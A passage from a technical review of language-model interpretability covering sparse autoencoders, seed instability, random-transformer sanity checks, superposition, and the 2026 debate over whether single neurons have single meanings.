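Many researchers call these hidden units latents, because it is an open question whether they match the model's own features. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each latent's activation by a direction dᵢ and adds up the results:

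x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

The directions dᵢ are the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than *x* has coordinates. Training adjusts all these weights by gradient descent to reduce the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by making every activation tiny and every direction long.

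The penalty steers the dictionary towards the directions used to build the activations. Suppose exactly one of the three features at 120 degrees in a plane is active at a time, with the value 1. Three latents along the feature directions reconstruct every activation vector perfectly, and so do four latents that point both ways along the two axes. The latent activations add up to 1 for every feature with the first dictionary, but to 1, 1.37 and 1.37 with the second, so the penalty favours the feature directions.

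The penalty also makes activations too small. If one latent with a direction of length 1 reconstructs a feature of value 1, the loss at activation f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest activations for each input.

### Readable directions

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic popularised the method in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 latents, including some for DNA sequences and legal language. One of the researchers rated 162 features drawn from the neurons and the latents and found the latents much easier to interpret.

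Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages. One for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. But 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

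Judgments from a single rater who helped write the paper are weak evidence of readability. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) collected 15,720 responses from 560 people about neurons and directions in ResNet50, an image classifier. They started from 80 neurons and took the 300 images that activated each one most. They then split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, using non-negative matrix factorisation, an older relative of the sparse autoencoder, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated either the neuron or the direction, and nine that did not. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group.

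People did significantly better with the directions, especially in the deepest layers. Removing a direction also reduced the classifier's score for its answer more than removing a neuron did. This is good evidence that directions are easier to interpret than neurons. It doesn't show that a layer has more features than neurons, because the researchers didn't try to list all of a layer's features.

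### From readable to explained

A layer with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature, so its code must be distributed. The large dictionaries learned by autoencoders seem to show that layers do have more features than neurons, but only if the dictionaries' directions belong to the model and are not products of the autoencoder. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on a six-level scale.

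| Claim about a feature | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better with the activations than without them |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to within a stated error |
| Identification | The method finds the feature's actual direction |
| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces its activations |
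| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions that it was not fitted to |

A higher level doesn't always imply the lower ones. For instance, a reconstruction can preserve the model's behaviour even if none of the directions in it match the model's.

The counting argument depends on identifying features, and finding a readable pattern in a direction isn't enough to identify one. In a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, people looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons or random directions in the language model BERT. They found a pattern in 80% of cases for single neurons and 82% for random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences.

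A code can also be distributed without having more features than neurons, as the rotated two-feature code showed. Finding one direction that combines many units and that the model uses is enough to show that a code is distributed. Templeton and colleagues found that artificially raising or lowering a latent's activation changed Claude's output in ways that fit the latent's description, but they picked the examples and tuned the strength of the intervention by hand.

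Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from the model's activations, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, the classifier was only 24.4% accurate for the group it did worst on. A person then read descriptions of the 67 latents that most affected the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for that group rose to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random latents left it at 24.4%. This is evidence that the chosen latents together contributed to the classifier's errors, but it doesn't show that any one of them is a feature of the model.

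### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If the directions an autoencoder finds are properties of the model, retraining the autoencoder should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Both saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents across the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of its partner (the cosine is the dot product of two directions scaled to length 1). Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were in a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

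Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

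How well the latents from different training runs agree depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training, and a sparsity penalty in place of the top-k rule. In dictionaries of only 3,072 latents, Leask and colleagues (2025) found a close match for 94% of them. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, but Shi and colleagues note that its autoencoders trained only to preserve the model's output learned different latents each time.

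In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which latents fail to reappear from run to run. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents were far from that average, with many reappearing in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

The stable latents contributed most to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable latents had little effect on either, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones to allow for their lower activity. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns: 38.9% of their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

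Together, however, the unstable latents covered much the same part of activation space in every run, so they weren't simply noise. Any two perpendicular axes in a plane describe it equally well. If no pair fits the data better than the others, runs with different seeds can find the same plane but learn different axes. In such cases an autoencoder can identify a group of dimensions without identifying any single direction in it.

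The counting argument still holds if we count only the latents that different seeds share. In Llama 3 8B, these are 30% of 131,000 latents, or about 39,000 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. But agreement between seeds only rules out chance in the autoencoder's starting weights as the explanation. The training text could produce the same directions every time, regardless of what the model had learned from it.

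### Random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of latents from each autoencoder, and was scored on how well it could use each description to identify the tokens that activated the latent. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for random transformers were close to those for trained ones. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

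That control suggests an explanation. In an ordinary random transformer, a word still enters with the same vector each time. Suppose the input is a sum of overlapping feature directions. Multiplying it by a random matrix R gives

Rx = f₁(Rw₁) + f₂(Rw₂) + …

which is a sum of the same number of directions with the same feature values. A random layer can therefore pass on structure that was already in its input. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random layers with a ReLU make activations look sparser, but they left open which effect explains their main result.

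Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random transformers when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models, latents mostly responded to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the usual average scores do not show whether autoencoders learn more from trained models than from random ones.

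These results weaken claims about what a model has learned more than they weaken the claim that its code is distributed. If a random network gives each of 50,000 tokens a random vector with 4,096 coordinates, its code for tokens is distributed without any training, and an autoencoder that finds token directions is correct.

Defenders of the method have also questioned the scoring. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the findings but attributed them partly to the automated descriptions. Tests with known answers support this reply. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a transformer that predicts chess moves, then tried to reconstruct the board from the latents. Their best autoencoders scored 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for those trained on a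 random transformer. The autoencoders therefore recovered information that the model had learned to represent, though less than linear probes, which scored 0.98.

### Dictionaries close to their random start

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested whether autoencoders can find directions known to exist. They built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents, one for each direction. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them found just 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most frequent. The fourth type, top-k, found 43%, and it found 99.9% in an easier test where all features were equally common. Good reconstruction is therefore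 poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true directions.

They then trained autoencoders on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. In some, they froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. In others, they let each dictionary direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

| Measure | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained |
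|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a named concept from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a subject but not others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures aren't enough to show that a dictionary contains meaningful features. They call this a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

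The restricted dictionaries had more freedom than the phrase "close to random" suggests. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by 37 degrees. That is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its starting direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Completely frozen decoders did clearly worse on some measures, explaining 58% of the variance in one comparison and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts. They found named concepts about as well, probably because some of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance.

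Learned directions also did better in a more demanding causal test. Makelov and colleagues (2025) used sentences in which GPT-2 must predict who receives something, and tried to change its answer by editing only a few latents. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary frozen at its random starting values did markedly worse than trained ones.

The standard tests have other faults. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin recommends abandoning two measures from the main benchmark suite. On artificial data, one of these measures ranked 11 of 35 trained autoencoders above a dictionary that had the true directions and exactly correct activations.

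### Why latents are not a count of features

Even a dictionary of meaningful directions may not have one latent per feature. Wider dictionaries often split a latent into several narrower ones. These may represent finer features, but splitting can also lower the training loss when there are no finer features to find. Makelov and colleagues constructed data from just two clusters, and a dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss on it than the best dictionary of two.

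The sparsity penalty can also keep a latent from activating on some examples of its feature. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "begins with S" and "is the word *short*". Whenever the second feature is active, so is the first. Using both latents takes a total activation of 2. A single latent along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty favors switching off the "begins with S" latent for this word. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this case in Gemma 2 2B and call the effect absorption. Describing the latent as "begins with S" would fit its strongest examples but be wrong for "short".

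Many latents also seem to be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of their variance with 2,304 latents, about four of which were active per direction. So the 12 million live latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary are not evidence that the model has 12 million features. That dictionary could still be missing many features, as Templeton and colleagues believed.

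### What the dictionaries leave out

A dictionary that explains 65% of the variance leaves 35% unexplained, and making it larger may not remove the whole remainder. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the unexplained fraction for a dictionary of *F* latents as

0.186 + 2.708 F^(−0.317)

This gives about 25% for 131,000 latents and 22% for a million, and never falls below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation, and better methods might get below it. Linear regression on the activations can predict part of the remainder, so it isn't all noise.

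A component's share of the variance is also a poor guide to its effect on the model's behaviour. In a 2026 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's activation vector into two parts. One part, a sum of a few directions chosen for their effect on the model's later words, held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped.

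Unexplained activations are a serious obstacle to explaining faithfully how a model works. When Marks and colleagues removed the reconstruction errors in the residual stream from their account of a model's computation, it largely stopped reproducing the model's behaviour. In a later study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers judged that a related method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

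### Features that are curves

All these methods assume that a feature is one direction with a variable strength, but some properties don't fit that description. Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a plane. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing the activations in that plane had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer, so the circle carries information that the models use. The circle may not be a single feature, since Prieto and colleagues produced a similar one by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

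A dictionary could cover such a circle with seven latents, one for each day. It would then have seven readable directions in a two-dimensional plane, although there may be only one feature. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found something similar for other curved features in Llama 3.1 8B, where many latents each responded to a limited range of values. This resembles the overlapping zones of coarse coding. It could also explain some of the disagreement between seeds, because a curve can be divided up in many equally good ways.

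Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, treats the whole curve as the thing to recover. A representation manifold is the set of points that the activations trace out as a property varies continuously. For a property *z* such as a year, the point is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

where the uₖ are directions and the fₖ are functions of the year. Everything else the model represents adds further vectors to this one. Modell's probe first searches for functions of the year that a linear readout can predict from the activations, and then finds the direction that goes with each.

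Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The years formed a curve that bends through several dimensions, and a linear readout could roughly separate the decades along it. Some functions of the year were easier to read from the activations than the year itself. Adding vectors that follow the curve changed the release years the model gave, which is causal evidence that the model uses this representation. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the probe needs labels, so it can only find the curve for a property that someone has already named.

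## Whether single neurons in language models have single meanings

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had largely given up on interpreting single neurons. In 2026, several groups re-examined single neurons in language models with better tools and found that most were much easier to describe than earlier evidence had suggested.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Doubts that single neurons have single meanings began with InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described neurons in it that detect simple things such as curves, and others that detect floppy ears or wheels. They concluded that not every neuron would have an understandable meaning, even if someone investigated it seriously. One neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to a description quoted in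 Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit, a group of neurons and the connections between them. One layer had a neuron for cars. In the next layer, the network seemed to spread its representation of cars over several neurons that otherwise detected dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as a way to save neurons, since later neurons could recover "car" from the combination. This was their original example of superposition.

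Neurons in language models seemed even less likely to have single meanings. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, the explanation captured more than half the variance in a neuron's activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. A neuron could fail this test because it had several unrelated meanings or because GPT-4 had described it badly.

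Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he recalls another discouraging result, from Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer transformer. Their rater scored neurons for interpretability from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

Some later work on image classifiers had similar results. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations of AlexNet, another early classifier, were less complete and harder to understand when based on single neurons than when based on principal components. The study attributes this to AlexNet's distributed code.

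### Small circuits of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a language model needs for one behaviour, making verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, a model should score "are" higher than "is", and after "The athlete that the managers" it should score "like" higher than "likes". The measure *m* is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one.

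The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributes to *m*, kept the neurons with the highest estimates as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(whole model) − m(none))

where "none" means that every neuron is at its average. If *m* is 4 for the whole model, 0 for none and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula after averaging out only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

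In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately for each token position, so the number of distinct neurons could be even lower. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, each of which is a weighted sum over all 14,336 neurons in the layer. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They argue that the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to line features up with neurons, and that nothing similar happens to the output coordinates. A more accurate way of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

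Neurons have another advantage over a learned dictionary, which always leaves some of the activations unexplained. A circuit made of neurons doesn't have this problem, because the neurons are parts of the model itself.

Small circuits don't show that each neuron has one meaning. Every test sentence followed one of four simple templates, so a neuron that helps with plural verbs but also responds to something quite different in other text would still have counted as part of the circuit.

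### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata reopened that question by re-examining the pictures that activate the cat-and-car neuron. He concluded that it detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

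"V shape" describes the neuron better than "cats and cars" because it also covers the pool table and the train, though it less obviously fits the cat legs in the 2020 description. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that both share the V shape. He counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

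Cammarata also rejects the original reading of the car circuit. If the network had stored the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from that combination, but he reports that none does. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second such circuit. The lack of a second example is weaker evidence, because few people were still tracing circuits of single neurons after the field moved on to dictionaries.

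Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This differs from the toy models of superposition, which suggest that a network with too few neurons will overlap unrelated features.

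This is stronger evidence than a new description of one neuron, because he varied the amount of room and observed the effect. But it comes from one family of image classifiers and depends on his judgement of what is easy to interpret.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing begins to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

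Superposition and recursive generalization both produce neurons that respond to several things, but the combinations differ. In superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, and many other pairings would have worked equally well, so the particular mixture is largely arbitrary. In recursive generalization, each new thing a neuron responds to is related in some way to an earlier one.

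Some neurons respond to inputs that look unrelated but turn out to have something in common. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

However, a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so a list of what activates a neuron after training is poor evidence for recursive generalization. Snapshots from during training are better evidence, because they show whether the neuron acquired its triggers in the order of the chain. Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever he has watched neurons develop during training.

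### What counts as one job

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles." Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron with one job for each sign could count as two successes even if the jobs were unrelated. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

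The estimate also depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the Titanic, and more weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this problem and says he doesn't think a single score matters much. When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

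As thezvi points out, the 90% and OpenAI's 1.7% aren't directly comparable, because they concern different models and different tests, though news reports often set them side by side. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata used new tools on a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project.

| Year | Model | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
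| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | A short automatic explanation captures over half the variance | 1.7% of neurons |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of neurons |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job | About 90% of poles |

The difference between the tests matters much more than the sampling error, which is only about four percentage points either way with 500 neurons. Suppose a neuron's strongest activations all come from text about the Titanic, but this text accounts for only 40% of the variance in its activations, and weak responses to other topics account for the rest. "Responds to the Titanic" would fail the 2023 test, even though the neuron has one main meaning by the 2026 standard. So nobody knows how much of the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better explanations and how much from an easier test.

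Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the new standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" illustrates his point. The two are historically connected within the neuron, but someone who knew only that it had responded could not tell which was in the text.

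Whether a neuron has a single meaning depends on what counts as one thing, a problem that localists and their critics also had with grandmother cells. Cammarata says that one of the most common types of neuron tracks a feeling or social cue, such as feeling vindicated when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Someone could call that one concept or a combination of four or five.

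People are also good at finding themes. In the 2021 experiment with BERT, they found patterns in random directions about as often as in single neurons. A figure of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for random directions.

Other researchers objected to the essay's optimism, which Chris Potts of Stanford University called little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). His figure does not contradict Cammarata's estimate, since researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network uses its output.

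Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, also sells interpretability. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion, partly to develop its main product. Goodfire benefits if customers and investors believe that people can understand large models, so results from other groups are stronger evidence here. Arora and colleagues worked at Transluce, a separate research organisation, and at Stanford.

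### Strong and weak activations

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how much the model depends on weak activations. In each layer, the experts that process a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, this increase would lower the probability the model typically gives the correct next token by about 6%.

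A description of a neuron can therefore leave out most of its weak activations and still cover most of what the neuron does for the model. But the 320 neurons differ from token to token, so the model couldn't necessarily do without 92% of its neurons altogether.

Tigges and colleagues then looked for different uses of the same neuron. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons its output had affected, then grouped similar activations into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more effect than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method avoids some of the argument about what counts as one concept, because it groups activations by their causes and effects in the network rather than by whether a reader finds the texts similar. The researchers accept that some neurons are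 polysemantic.

They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test. "Places in the western United States" would be a poor description of a neuron for Colorado, but it would still distinguish most passages about Colorado from random text.

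Simulating a neuron from its description is a harder test. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, one token at a time. The predicted values repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. An agent could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These results are better evidence that the descriptions are right, because knowing only a neuron's vague theme would not be enough to produce them.

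The results might not hold for unusual inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used, and lists several kinds of text that would make a better test, including gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers often most want to predict how a model will behave on such inputs.

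### Larger models need more neurons per token

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group that posts as inneratom-ai repeated the ablation on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The group fixed the allowed rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token.

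In Gemma 3, a family of dense models from Google, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still had to keep about 20 times as many.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
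| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that Goodfire's 7.8% looks too low because it leaves out neurons in the shared expert, which processes every token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alongside the experts chosen by the router. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert's 512 neurons per layer untouched. With those included, the model kept 832 of 4,608 active neurons, or about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

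Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model seem very selective when tested only on the tokens that the router sends to their expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

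None of this refutes the claim that most neurons have one main function. How many neurons a token needs is a separate question from how many things each neuron responds to, as Bowers and colleagues' networks for lists of words showed. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a clear meaning, a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model handles one token would have 286,000 parts.

That number is far larger than the 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuit because a complete prediction takes many more neurons than a narrow contrast. Their circuit had to preserve only the difference between two forms of a verb, and the remaining neurons stayed at their average activations. The networks in the later study had to predict every kind of token almost as well as before, with the remaining neurons set to zero.

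### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most attempts to label neurons rely on the texts that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines the neurons' outputs instead. An MLP neuron adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream whatever activates it. A neuron that responds to two unrelated inputs therefore shifts the input to later layers along the same line in both cases, though possibly in opposite directions.

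One of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, responds to text about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It is clearly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John". An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs does not mention the name. Cammarata makes a similar point about the Titanic neuron. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but his tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

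Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, interpreted neurons' output vectors and tested their interpretations by switching the neurons off. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once.

This claim is narrower than Cammarata's. It allows a neuron to respond to unrelated things at different times, as long as each contribution makes sense by itself. It also allows "John" to count as one concept, although a computer program and an evangelist have little in common except the name. Still, it comes from outside Goodfire and agrees with Goodfire's finding that arbitrary mixtures are rare.

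Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network when moved to other layers. Many researchers had thought that the same direction in the stream means different things at different depths, in which case a neuron's output would need a new interpretation for each layer that uses it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether single neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen for their meaning detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. If the neurons' labels were only a reader's impression, they would be unlikely to work in both tests.

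### One meaning per neuron, many neurons per concept

Even if every neuron in a language model had exactly one meaning, the code could still be distributed, because a local code also requires each concept to have its own neuron. Thorpe's eight-unit code, for instance, has a unit for each colour and each shape but none for a red circle.

The cat-and-car neuron is similar if Cammarata is right that it detects V shapes. It would then have one meaning, but its activation alone wouldn't distinguish a cat from a car. The network would have to combine it with other neurons, perhaps for fur or headlights, so the network's representation of cats would be more clearly distributed than if the neuron had two meanings.

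Combinations of neurons can also matter in ways that their separate meanings don't reveal. In the exclusive-or network, for example, each hidden unit is easy to describe, but only the two together represent the property that the network computes. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda has a similar worry about safety, which is that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. He therefore thinks researchers have to understand how neurons work together in circuits.

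The measurements from 2026 suggest that such combinations are typical. Llama 3.1 8B used about 200 neurons for a single yes-or-no distinction, whether a verb should be singular or plural. Some of these neurons may respond only to certain nouns or sentence structures, and so have quite specific meanings. In that case, the model represents "plural" through many specific neurons together.

Even if every neuron had a single meaning, that would not remove superposition from the residual stream either. The 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B write to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. If each neuron writes a different feature, the features' directions have to overlap. By the Welch bound, at least one pair must have an overlap of about 0.016 or more, even if the directions are spaced as evenly as possible. A single overlap of that size is harmless, but thousands of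 neurons are active on each token, and their contributions add up. A concept that is easy to read from one neuron's activation can therefore be harder to read from the stream.

Facts also tend to be stored across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons had meanings related to the fact.

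## Where the facts a language model knows are stored

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must get the city from its weights, because the prompt doesn't mention it. One way to look for those weights is to track how the model computes the answer.

### From "Space Needle" to "Seattle"

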